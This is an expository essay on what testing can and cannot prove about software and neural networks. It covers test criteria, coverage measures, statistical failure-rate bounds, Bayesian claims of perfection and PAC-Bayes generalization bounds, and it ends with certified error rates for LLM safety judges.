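In 1970, Dijkstra wrote that testing can never show the absence of bugs. Five years later, Goodenough and Gerhart proved a theorem about when testing can show it. They called a rule for choosing tests a criterion, and called a test set complete if it satisfies the criterion. A criterion is reliable if the program either passes every complete test set or fails every one. It is valid if, whenever the program has a failure, at least one complete test set reveals it.

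The earlier classifier fails on every snow-covered stop sign and on nothing else. The criterion "any 1,000 pictures of stop signs" is valid, because some of those sets include a snow-covered sign, but not reliable, because others don't. "Any 1,000 pictures taken in summer" is reliable but not valid, because the classifier passes every such set. "Any 1,000 pictures that include a snow-covered stop sign" is both reliable and valid, but to know that, a tester would already have to know where the failures are.

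The theorem states that a program is correct on every input if it passes one complete test set for a criterion that is reliable and valid. Suppose the program fails on some input. Because the criterion is valid, the program fails some complete test set. Because the criterion is reliable, it then fails all of them, which contradicts its having passed one. Goodenough and Gerhart admit that the theorem isn't deep, since they chose the definitions to make it work. They conclude that in some cases a test is a proof of correctness.

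This doesn't refute Dijkstra's argument about black boxes, because someone still has to prove that the criterion is reliable and valid. The proof is trivial for exhaustive testing, because its only complete test set contains every input. Validity is also easy to prove for any criterion that allows each input to appear in some complete test set, which leaves reliability as the hard part.

Test results alone cannot establish that a test criterion is reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if a program passes either all or none of the complete test sets (those that satisfy the criterion), and valid if at least one of them reveals a failure whenever the program is incorrect. A correct program passes every test, so any criterion is reliable and valid for it, even "try one picture of your choice". Once a program has passed a complete test set, saying that the criterion is reliable and valid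 for that program is equivalent to saying that the program is correct. Zhu, Hall and May report in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* that Weyuker and Ostrand observed in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If a criterion isn't valid, the program has a failure that no complete test set reveals, so the program passes all of them and the criterion is reliable.

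The theorem becomes useful when someone can prove a criterion reliable and valid for a whole class of programs without first checking whether a particular program is correct. "Any three different numbers" is such a criterion for programs whose error is a polynomial of degree at most 2. *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) treats testing as a special kind of proof with two parts, showing that the criterion is good enough and running the tests. Bougé notes that a conclusion about infinitely many inputs needs a prior assumption that also covers infinitely many. *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* (Bernot, 1992) adds that the number of tests depends on how strong the assumptions are.

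A common assumption of this kind is that the input space divides into groups whose members either all pass or all fail, so one test per group is enough. Bougé calls this a uniformity hypothesis. It is plausible for a program that calculates tax in the same way for everyone in an income bracket. For a stop-sign classifier, a tester might group pictures by weather and viewing angle, but *g* violates the hypothesis for any group that contains its hidden picture and at least one other. The tester therefore needs evidence other than test results that the classifier treats the pictures in each group alike.

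### Why no general method can choose the tests

No algorithm can produce, for every program, a finite set of tests whose success would prove the program correct. Zhu and colleagues credit this result to a 1976 paper by the computer scientist William Howden and say that researchers moved from searching for ideal criteria to searching for practical approximations.

A program that searches for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture shows why it can be hard to choose tests that prove a program correct. Given a whole number *n*, it checks every even number from 4 up to *n* and outputs "found" or "none". The program counts as correct only if it outputs "none" for every *n*. If the smallest counterexample is *k*, the program passes on every *n* below *k* and fails from *k* onward. A test set that could prove the program correct would have to contain a number at least as large as *k*, whatever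 *k* is. Mathematicians could therefore use an algorithm that produced such a set to find out how far they need to search before they can declare the conjecture true.

An algorithm that could choose a sufficient finite test set for any program would also let us decide whether any given computation ever stops. We would write a program that runs the computation for *n* steps and answers "stopped" or "still running", and its test set would show how long we need to wait. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every computation, so no algorithm can choose sufficient tests for every program.

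This argument applies only to programs with infinitely many possible inputs, so it doesn't cover the stop-sign classifier. For the classifier, an algorithm could return the whole input space as the test set. In principle, a single test is always enough. If the classifier fails on some picture, testing that picture reveals the failure, and if it never fails, any picture will do. But choosing that test requires already knowing whether the classifier ever fails, so finding a small sufficient test set can be as hard as proving the universal claim directly.

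### Does neuron coverage meet the standard?

One of the practical approximations is code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run. Goodenough and Gerhart explain why running every part of a program is not a reliable test, using the example of a programmer who checks whether three numbers are equal by asking whether (*X* + *Y* + *Z*)/3 = *X*. The inputs 1, 1, 1 correctly give "equal", and 1, 2, 3 correctly give "not equal". Those two tests run both branches of the program, but the inputs 2, 1, 3 wrongly give "equal". A program can also lack a branch it needs, such as a check for division by zero, and coverage measures only the code that exists.

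A neural network's code has hardly any branches, because the same few lines of arithmetic handle every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. The 10,000 test pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments on other networks in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the units, and it reports that a network can still behave incorrectly on unusual inputs after coverage is complete.

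Full coverage isn't a reliable criterion, because the heater can pass one test set that covers every unit and fail another. The bump's three units compute ReLU(*x* − 20.02), ReLU(*x* − 20.05) and ReLU(*x* − 20.08). At 100 degrees all three outputs are almost 80, far above any ordinary threshold. A single test at 100 degrees therefore covers all three units, but their contributions cancel there, so the test doesn't reveal the failure at 20.05 degrees. Adding 20.05 degrees to any test set that covers every unit and that the heater passes gives a set that still covers every unit, but the heater fails it.

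Later criteria divide each unit's output range into many sections, or apply to combinations of units. The finer division makes full coverage harder to reach, but it doesn't show that the inputs within a section behave alike. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause an error, are spread throughout the small regions that such criteria define. An acceptable output for one input in a region is therefore weak evidence about the other inputs in that region.

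A more recent measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), uses the variances and covariances of the units' outputs instead of thresholds. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that its value can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a unit the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. The measure's inventors suggested counting a test only if it raises the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The final value here is 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first, but 100 if +10 and −10 do. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order could lower the value by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no upper limit, so no test set ever counts as complete, and Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem does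 not apply.

Coverage cannot prove that a model has no failures, and the evidence that it helps find them is mixed at best. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes research that found only a weak correlation between coverage and robustness. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on five language models. Inputs designed to cause errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with random noise did, which suggests that the criteria were mostly responding to novelty. The criteria were better at measuring variety. In 30 of 33 setups, they reflected how many categories of input a test set contained, so a developer can reasonably use them to notice that a test set is too uniform.

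Finitely many tests can prove a universal claim if the developer uses the network's weights to choose them. Suppose the heater's network has one layer of ReLU units. Each unit switches on or off at a single temperature, which the developer can calculate from its weights. The output follows a straight line between neighboring switching points, so its highest value between them is at one of the two ends. Tests at 0 degrees, at 100 degrees and at every switching point therefore either prove that the output never exceeds 10 or find a failure. For the bump, the switching points are 20.02, 20.05 and 20.08 degrees, and the test at 20.05 finds the failure. With 50 units, 52 tests are enough to settle the claim for the whole range.

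## What does a clean test run show about the failure rate?

Testing the heater at its switching points works because there are few of them and someone can calculate where they are. Developers of larger networks usually draw test inputs at random instead. If the network passes every test, they can put an upper limit on its failure rate for the distribution they drew from.

A classifier that always gives the same picture the same label can still have a failure rate, which is the total probability of all the pictures it gets wrong. Existing safety standards set no target probabilities for software because it fails systematically rather than at random, according to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022). Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that a program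 is simply correct or incorrect. But it receives an unpredictable series of inputs from its surroundings, so its failures come at unpredictable times.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose the failure rate is *p* and testers draw *n* inputs independently. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A network that fails on one input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, a 5% chance of passing 3,000, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000.

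The bound comes from running this calculation backwards. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true failure rate is higher than this bound, a clean run had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the bound has a confidence level of 95%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence it is about 4.6/*n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the network's failure rate is at most about 0.0003. At that rate, a billion inputs would produce about 300,000 failures. This is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero, but the clean run alone doesn't support a smaller upper limit at the same confidence level.

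The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs, so ten thousand clean tests give the same bound for a network with 20 possible inputs as for the stop-sign classifier with its 10^2,466 pictures. It doesn't include the network's design either, so the bound holds even for a network like *g*, which someone built to fail on one hidden picture. A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. For safety-critical software, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists 30,000 clean tests as the requirement for showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and 46,000 at 99%.

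### What can make the bound wrong

The formula multiplies the chances of passing each test, which is correct only if the tests are independent. Suppose the classifier's 10,000 test pictures are video frames from 100 drives, and all the frames from one drive pass or fail together because the weather on that drive determines whether the classifier reads signs correctly. The testers then have only 100 independent results, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.03%.

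Tests can also affect each other through a system's memory. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of Linux, which leaves part of its memory uncleared when it starts and uses the contents to generate random numbers, so one run can depend on the run before it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent can include this doubt in the calculation and still get a cautious bound.

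The network also has to stay the same. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) discuss a protection system that had to shut a nuclear reactor down safely in an emergency. The target was a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 with 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 clean tests. If a test failed, engineers would have to fix the fault, and Littlewood and Wright asked how many clean tests the repaired system should then have to pass.

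Requiring another 4,603 clean tests after a failure gives no credit for the tests that passed before it. Littlewood and Wright show that this requirement can still be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence of poor quality. By their calculation, a failure on the first test should be followed by 6,634 clean ones, and a failure on the 1,000th by 5,635. These numbers assume that the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. They concede that a bad repair could raise the rate by any amount, but their model leaves out this possibility. Retraining a network can change all its weights at once, so the omission matters more for networks than for a program with one corrected line.

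Littlewood and Wright also point out that any system will eventually pass if the testers keep repeating the test. Suppose a developer retrains a classifier 20 times and tests each version on 10,000 new pictures, and every version has a failure rate of 0.0003. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep that chance at 5%, the developer would need 20,000 new pictures per version. Reusing the same 10,000 pictures would be worse, because after the first round the developer would be adapting the network to the test pictures.

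Finally, the testers must notice every failure. If they catch only half of the failures, at random, 10,000 clean tests limit the rate of noticed failures to 0.0003 and the true rate to 0.0006. If they always miss a certain kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how common it is. For example, a person who labels test pictures and doesn't recognize snow-covered stop signs will count every failure on them as a pass. Ladkin and Littlewood add that one failure can hide another, and that testers have to count the hidden ones too.

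Even careful testers can overlook something that affects the result. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A long record of clean runs with GPS available would not have revealed this dependence. The bound also applies only if inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test inputs.

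### From a low rate to no failures

A clean random sample can support the claim that a network has no failures, but only if the sample is enormous. If a network fails on even one possible input, its failure rate is at least the probability of that input. So if the sample bounds the failure rate below the probability of the least likely input, the rate must be zero.

When there are *N* equally likely inputs, each has probability 1/*N*. To bring the bound 3/*n* below 1/*N*, the testers need more than 3*N* random tests, whereas trying each input once takes only *N*.

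If a network has 20 equally likely inputs, testers need 59 random draws without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that no input fails. This is because 59 draws have a 95% chance of including any given input. But random draws repeat some inputs and miss others, so on average about one input is still untested after 59 draws. Testing each of the 20 inputs once takes about a third as many tests and shows for certain whether any of them fails.

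Random testing needs more tests when some inputs are rare. If one of the 20 inputs has a probability of one in a million, the threshold rises to three million random tests, while 20 chosen tests, one for each input, still settle the claim. The least likely of the stop-sign classifier's pictures has a probability of at most 1 in 10^2,466, so the classifier would need at least 3 × 10^2,466 random tests.

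No number of random tests can show that the heater's network never fails. Its input can be any temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, so there is no least likely input whose probability sets a minimum for a nonzero failure rate. However low a bound the testers establish, someone can build a network that fails only in a range of temperatures so narrow that its failure rate is lower still.

Random sampling is a good way to show that failures are uncommon, but a poor way to show that there are none. Whether a low failure rate is acceptable depends on how often people use the system and how bad a failure is.

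### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated the statistical requirements for life-critical software. Their example was a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10^−9, or one in a billion. If failures come at a constant rate, such a system runs for an average of at least 10^10 hours before it fails.

| Copies tested at the same time | Average time until the first failure |
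|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These figures are optimistic, because one failure is not enough to estimate a rate with any precision. By the 3/*n* rule, a clean run would have to last about three times as long to give 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli also note that the systems they considered were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

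The calculation assumes that testing runs at the same speed as real use. A system that receives ten inputs per second gets 360,000 in ten hours, so to meet the target, its probability of failure per input must be at most about 2.8 × 10^−15. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 10^15 clean tests. Testing takes less time if the software can run much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of tests lasting a tenth of a second each could show that a system with only one input per month meets the target.

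A neural network can also process stored pictures much faster than a car's camera records them. At a million pictures per second, 10^15 tests would take about 32 years, or less with more computers. But the tests have to be independent draws from the conditions of use, and somebody has to know the right answer to each. A camera that takes ten pictures per second would need more than three million years to record 10^15 pictures. Butler and Finelli similarly note that, for conventional software, checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

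Many engineers hoped to avoid this problem by testing a program until it failed, fixing the bug, and repeating, recording the failure rate at each stage. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to these rates to predict how reliable the program is after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the fitted curve dropped by a factor of about four with each fix.

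According to that curve, the program's failure rate would fall to 2.8 × 10^−15 after 23 fixes. But engineers can't fix a bug until they find it, and the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs per second, finding it would take an average of 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The last bugs are nearly as rare as the failures that the target allows, so finding them takes nearly as much testing as confirming the target directly. The calculation also assumes that a curve fitted to failure rates above 0.0007 still holds at rates a hundred billion times lower, and nobody can check that without testing at those rates.

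Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in 10^12 runs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard and different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong. Testers could try to measure how often particular versions fail together, but for this level of reliability, joint failures must be so rare that measuring them takes as long as testing the whole system.

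Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also published in 1993. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor estimates how likely different failure rates are before testing, then updates those estimates with the results. If the assessor starts without a strong opinion, a period of operation without failure gives only about an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. The assessor would therefore need to see roughly a billion hours without failure before expecting another billion.

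### What prior beliefs add

The even chance follows from a short calculation. Suppose that before testing, the assessor considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. This is a *uniform prior*. Averaged over all these rates, the chance that *n* tests are all clean is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance that those *n* tests and the next *m* uses are all clean is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* uses are clean, given that the tests were:

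(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After *n* clean tests, the chance that the next *m* uses are all clean is about one half if *m* is about as large as *n*. For 10,000 clean tests and a billion later uses, the chance is about 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Wright argue that safety decisions should use predictions like this one instead of bounds on the failure rate. An assessor who starts with the uniform prior is 99% sure after 4,602 clean tests that the reactor system's failure rate is below one in 1,000; the ordinary confidence bound requires 4,603. Yet the chance that the system survives its next 1,000 demands is only 82%.

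Nearly 500,000 hours of testing without a failure can give 99% confidence that software fails less than once per 100,000 hours on average. This doesn't give 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure, because software that fails at exactly that rate has only a 37% chance of doing so. People easily confuse the two claims. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on evaluating software, suggests that such a test run can give 99% confidence that the software "will run for 100,000 hours without a failure".

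The uniform prior spreads belief smoothly over all failure rates, so it gives zero probability to a rate of exactly zero. The forecast of 1 in 100,000 depends on this. A Bayesian who thinks the network might be free of failures can instead assign some prior probability to a rate of zero.

Suppose an assessor gives a 10% chance to a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 90% uniformly. A network with a zero rate is certain to pass 10,000 tests. The uniform part gives a clean run a chance of only 1 in 10,001. The belief in a zero rate therefore rises to

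0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/10,001) = 99.9%.

A network with a zero failure rate never fails in use, so the chance of a billion uses without a failure is now also about 99.9%. Assigning a 10% prior probability to a zero rate changes the forecast from almost certain failure to almost certain success, based on the same 10,000 tests.

Most of the increase comes from the uniform prior on the other 90%, so it does not get around Butler and Finelli's result. A uniform prior gives even odds that the network fails on more than half of its inputs, which few people would believe of a network that had already done well in development. The clean run makes those high rates implausible, and most of the probability they lose moves to a failure rate of zero. An assessor who already expects any failures to be rare gets a very different answer.

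| Belief before testing | Belief in a zero rate after 10,000 clean tests | Chance that the next billion uses are clean |
|---|---|---|
| All rates from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0% | 0.001% |
| 10% zero, the rest uniform from 0 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% zero, the rest uniform from 0 to one in a million | 10.05% | 10.1% |
| One in a million zero, the rest uniform from 0 to 1 | 1% | 1% |

In the third row, the tests barely change the assessor's belief. A network that fails at most once in a million inputs would still almost certainly pass 10,000 tests, so passing them is very weak evidence that it never fails.

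Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, studied how far clean tests can raise confidence in a zero failure rate when an assessor can state only a few beliefs. Suppose the assessor is 50% sure that the failure rate is zero and 1% sure that it is above one in 1,000, but doesn't know how to distribute the remaining 49% between those values. In the worst case, nearly all of that 49% belongs to rates just above zero. Even 100,000 clean tests then raise the belief in a zero rate only from 50% to 50.5%, and more testing would barely raise it further. But if the assessor can rule out all rates between zero and one in 1,000, 10,000 clean tests raise the belief from 50% to 99.995%.

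Zhao and colleagues consider both extremes unreasonable because hardly anyone has grounds to rule out every small failure rate or to concentrate their belief on a single tiny one. If the beliefs about non-zero rates follow a smooth curve with a single peak, the same assessor's confidence rises from 50% to at least 78% after 10,000 clean tests and 96% after 100,000. These are numerical results for one family of curves, and the researchers don't claim the starting beliefs are realistic for any actual system.

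In a later paper, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) suggest no longer distinguishing a failure rate of zero from one that is nearly zero. They call software *quasi-perfect* if its failure rate is so low that it will probably never fail during its lifetime. A reactor's protection system might face two emergencies a year for 50 years, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 gives it a 99% chance of handling all 100 correctly. Testers can confirm a rate that low. A network that will be used a billion times needs a failure rate of about 10^−11 for the same 99% chance, and ruling out a higher rate by testing alone takes about 300 billion clean tests. Even then, the developer would have shown only that failures are unlikely in use, and the universal claim could still be false.

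### When is software "possibly perfect"?

Tests can't determine how much prior belief a zero failure rate deserves, so that belief needs another justification. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe one situation where they think there is one. They call software *perfect* if it will never have a critical failure, however long people use it, and *possibly perfect* if an assessor can reasonably assign a substantial probability to its being perfect.

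Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults. It was required to have a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. The backup is much simpler and doesn't depend on software, so its designers might have got everything right.

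Littlewood and Rushby multiply the main system's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect. They can do this because whether the backup is perfect depends on its design and doesn't change from one emergency to the next. Multiplying the two systems' failure rates would be wrong, as it was for Knight and Leveson's program versions, because an emergency that is hard for one system may be hard for the other. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. With a failure rate of one in 1,000 and a 1% chance of imperfection, the product is one in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs.

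*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes an explanation for how regulators can approve aircraft software without a million years of testing. The standard for the most critical aircraft software has 71 objectives, mostly about how developers specify, review and check their work. None of them measures a failure rate. Rushby argues that meeting them makes people more confident that the software has no faults. The probability of failure on one flight is the probability that the software is faulty, multiplied by the probability that faulty software fails on that flight. If an assessor is 99% sure that there are no faults, the chance of completing any number of flights without a software failure is at least 99%.

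Zhao and colleagues (2015) argue that a claim that software is perfect can be easier to believe than a claim that it has a tiny failure rate. An engineer can argue that a design is simple enough to get right. Someone who claims a failure rate of 10^−9 seems to admit that the software has faults, and then has to explain how anyone could know that they cause failures so rarely.

Someone must still estimate the probability that the software is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider it credible to put this probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for very simple software with a formal specification, a proof that the code meets it, and a clean test record. They acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, that regulators may be skeptical, and that a single failure in testing invalidates the claim. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims for the probability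 of perfection of a software-based system*, look for firmer support in the operating records of similar earlier systems.

A typical neural network resembles Sizewell's main system more than its backup. It is complicated, nobody designed it line by line, and it usually comes without a proof. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* describes components built from data as highly likely to retain systematic faults. An assessor who agrees should start with much less than 10% belief in a zero failure rate. As the last row of the table shows, a starting belief of one in a million reaches only 1% after 10,000 clean tests, even on the generous assumption that all other rates are equally likely. Reaching 99.9% would take about a billion clean tests.

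A very small network with a narrow task might deserve a higher starting belief, especially if someone has proved something about it. Most of the confidence would then come from the proof, and clean tests would mainly help rule out mistakes in the proof or in the statement of what the network is supposed to do.

Certainty that the failure rate is zero does not establish the universal claim. Zhao and colleagues define perfection relative to a particular operating environment. If people use the classifier that misreads snow-covered stop signs only where it never snows, pictures of those signs have zero probability. The classifier's failure rate is then zero and it counts as perfect under this definition, even though it gets every one of those pictures wrong.

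## Do generalization bounds from learning theory cover all inputs?

A clean test run limits the failure rate of a network that is already trained. Learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, studies how well a network that does well on its training examples will do on new inputs. Its generalization bounds are theorems that limit a network's average error on new inputs, given its average error on a sample from the same distribution. Many of these theorems hold for every possible distribution, but they limit only the average error, so they don't guarantee correct behavior on every input.

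### What "for every distribution" means

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant set out the standard framework in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). It later became known as *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. An algorithm receives *n* labeled examples, drawn independently from a distribution *D*, and outputs a rule *h* for labeling new inputs. A PAC guarantee has the form

for every D: P[error_D(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

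Here error_D(h) is the probability that *h* is wrong on one new input from *D*, and P is the probability over random samples of *n* examples.

"For every *D*" means that *n* examples are enough whatever the distribution is, so nobody needs to know it. The "probably" in the name refers to the confidence level 1 − δ, which is below 1 because an unlucky sample can mislead any algorithm. "Approximately correct" means that the rule may be wrong on some inputs, provided their total probability is at most ε. The same *D* supplies both the training examples and the new inputs.

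Suppose a fan should run at or above some unknown temperature *c*. An algorithm is given 3,000 temperatures, each labeled "on" or "off", and sets the switch at the lowest one labeled "on". The fan then fails to run at temperatures between *c* and the switch setting. Its failure rate can exceed 0.1% only if all 3,000 examples missed a range just above *c* that has a probability of at least 0.1%. The chance of that is at most 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. This bound holds for every distribution of temperatures, so it gives a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

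Yet if temperatures vary continuously, almost no sample will include *c*, so the algorithm sets the switch slightly too high. The fan then fails at *c* and at infinitely many temperatures just above it. The guarantee still holds, even though the claim that the fan is right at every temperature is false in almost every run.

The guarantee holds "for every *D*", but for each *D* it applies only to a rule learned from examples drawn from that *D*. Take a temperature at which the fan fails, and let *D* be the distribution that always produces that temperature. The guarantee for this *D* doesn't show that the fan is right there, because the training examples would also come from this *D*. The algorithm would see that temperature 3,000 times and set the switch there, which gives a different rule.

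A guarantee that did cover every input would put "for every" inside the brackets:

P[for every D′: error_D′(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Now the algorithm trains once, on examples from *D*, and the resulting rule *h* must do well on every other distribution *D*′. If *h* is wrong on a single input, its error is 100% on the distribution that always produces that input. So for any ε below 1, the part in brackets is equivalent to the universal claim that *h* is right on every input. PAC theory does not guarantee this, and the fan shows that even a very good learning algorithm can fail to achieve it.

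### Counting the networks that training could produce

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, is enough for a network that a developer chose before seeing any data. It guarantees that the chance of the network's true error exceeding its error on *n* random examples by more than *t* is at most e^(−2nt²).

Training breaks this argument, because it picks a network that does well on these particular examples. A developer who retrains a classifier 20 times and keeps the version that passes has the same problem on a small scale. The remedy is to make the statement hold for all candidates at once. Let *H* be the set of networks that training could have produced, and |*H*| their number. The chance that at least one of them has a gap larger than *t* is at most the sum of the separate chances, |*H*| · e^(−2nt²). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for *t* shows that, with probability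 at least 1 − δ, every network in *H* satisfies

true error ≤ sample error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The set *H* is finite for any network on a computer, because each weight takes up a fixed number of bits, but it can be enormous. A billion 16-bit weights have 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln|*H*| is about 1.1 × 10^10. Reducing the gap to 0.1 takes about 5.5 × 10^11 examples. With a million examples, the gap is about 74, so the theorem limits the error rate to roughly 7,400%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, meaning that it is true but useless, since no error rate exceeds 100%.

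If 80 bits are enough to specify the trained network, however, there are only 2^80 candidates, and ln|*H*| is about 55. With 792 examples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most about 0.19. If the network also gets every example right, a similar argument bounds its error rate by (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))/*n*, or 7.4% here. With a single candidate network, this formula reduces to the 3/*n* rule.

The fan's switching point can be any temperature, so its *H* is infinite and the formula doesn't apply. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had already dealt with such cases in 1971 by replacing the number of rules with what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The fan's rules can label one temperature either "on" or "off", but none of them labels a colder temperature "on" and a warmer one "off". Their VC dimension is therefore 1,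 while that of large neural networks is huge.

### Why the bounds were vacuous for so long

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, showed that image networks can memorize randomly labeled photographs. With ten possible labels, such a network gets about 90% of new photographs wrong, so the gap between its training error and its true error is about 0.9. A bound that holds for every distribution must also hold for randomly labeled photographs. If the bound depends only on the network's design and the number of examples, it has the same value for correctly labeled photographs, so it cannot guarantee a gap below about 0.9 for them either.

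A useful bound would have to depend on the particular network that training produced. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks in 2017. For a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, they proved an error rate of at most about 16%, compared with a measured rate of about 3%. Their bound applied to a network whose weights vary randomly around the trained values, based on the idea that the exact values hardly matter.

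The counting argument is an example of *uniform convergence*, which requires the gap to be small for every network in *H* at once. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter constructed problems in which trained networks do very well on new inputs, but uniform convergence still gives nearly vacuous bounds. In one of them, a network learns to tell apart points on two spheres, one just inside the other, in 1,000 dimensions. If someone moves every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and corrects its label, the network gets nearly all of the moved points wrong, even though they look just like another random sample. A uniform bound has to allow for this combination of network and sample, so it comes out close to 100%, even when *H* includes only networks that training produces.

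That example also shows how little an average rules out, because the network fails on nearly every point in a set of typical inputs even though its error rate is close to zero.

Progress since then has mostly come from making networks simpler. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds for image networks by compressing the networks, and in 2024 they extended the method to language models. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) write in *Bound to Disagree* that most bounds still either are vacuous for medium-sized and large networks or apply only to a modified version of the network.

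### Bounds from short descriptions

The counting argument divides the permitted chance of error, δ, equally among all the networks in *H*, but the division can also be unequal. Before seeing the data, a developer assigns each network *h* a share P(h), with the shares adding up to at most 1. The bound may then fail for *h* with probability δ · P(h), and the total chance of failure is still at most δ. In the formula, ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|*H*|.

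Compression bounds base each network's share on its description length. A network that takes *K* bits to describe in some agreed code gets a share of 2^(−K), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69*K*. The shares add up to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another. A trained network with a billion weights can therefore have a tight bound if its description is short.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, generalize this to a random choice among networks. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the distribution over networks after training has moved from the shares assigned beforehand. For a single network h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)).

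Researchers call the shares a prior, but the shares do not have to represent anyone's beliefs. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior the developer picks without looking at the sample, and a bad choice only makes the bound loose. By contrast, an assessor who gives a zero failure rate a 10% prior probability needs a reason for that number, because the conclusion depends on it.

### Certified error rates for safety judges

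Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied these ideas to language models that check whether another model's responses are safe. They fine-tuned each of five such judges, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, on four datasets of prompts and responses with safety labels.

The judges are far too large to describe in few bits, so Lamb and colleagues treat the original judge as part of the code and count only the bits that describe the changes. Their main comparison is with LoRA, a popular method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. On the largest dataset, which has 300,567 examples, even the shortest LoRA description took about 0.8 million bits. The simple formula above then gives a gap of 0.96, and adding the error rate of about 0.14 puts the bound above 100%.

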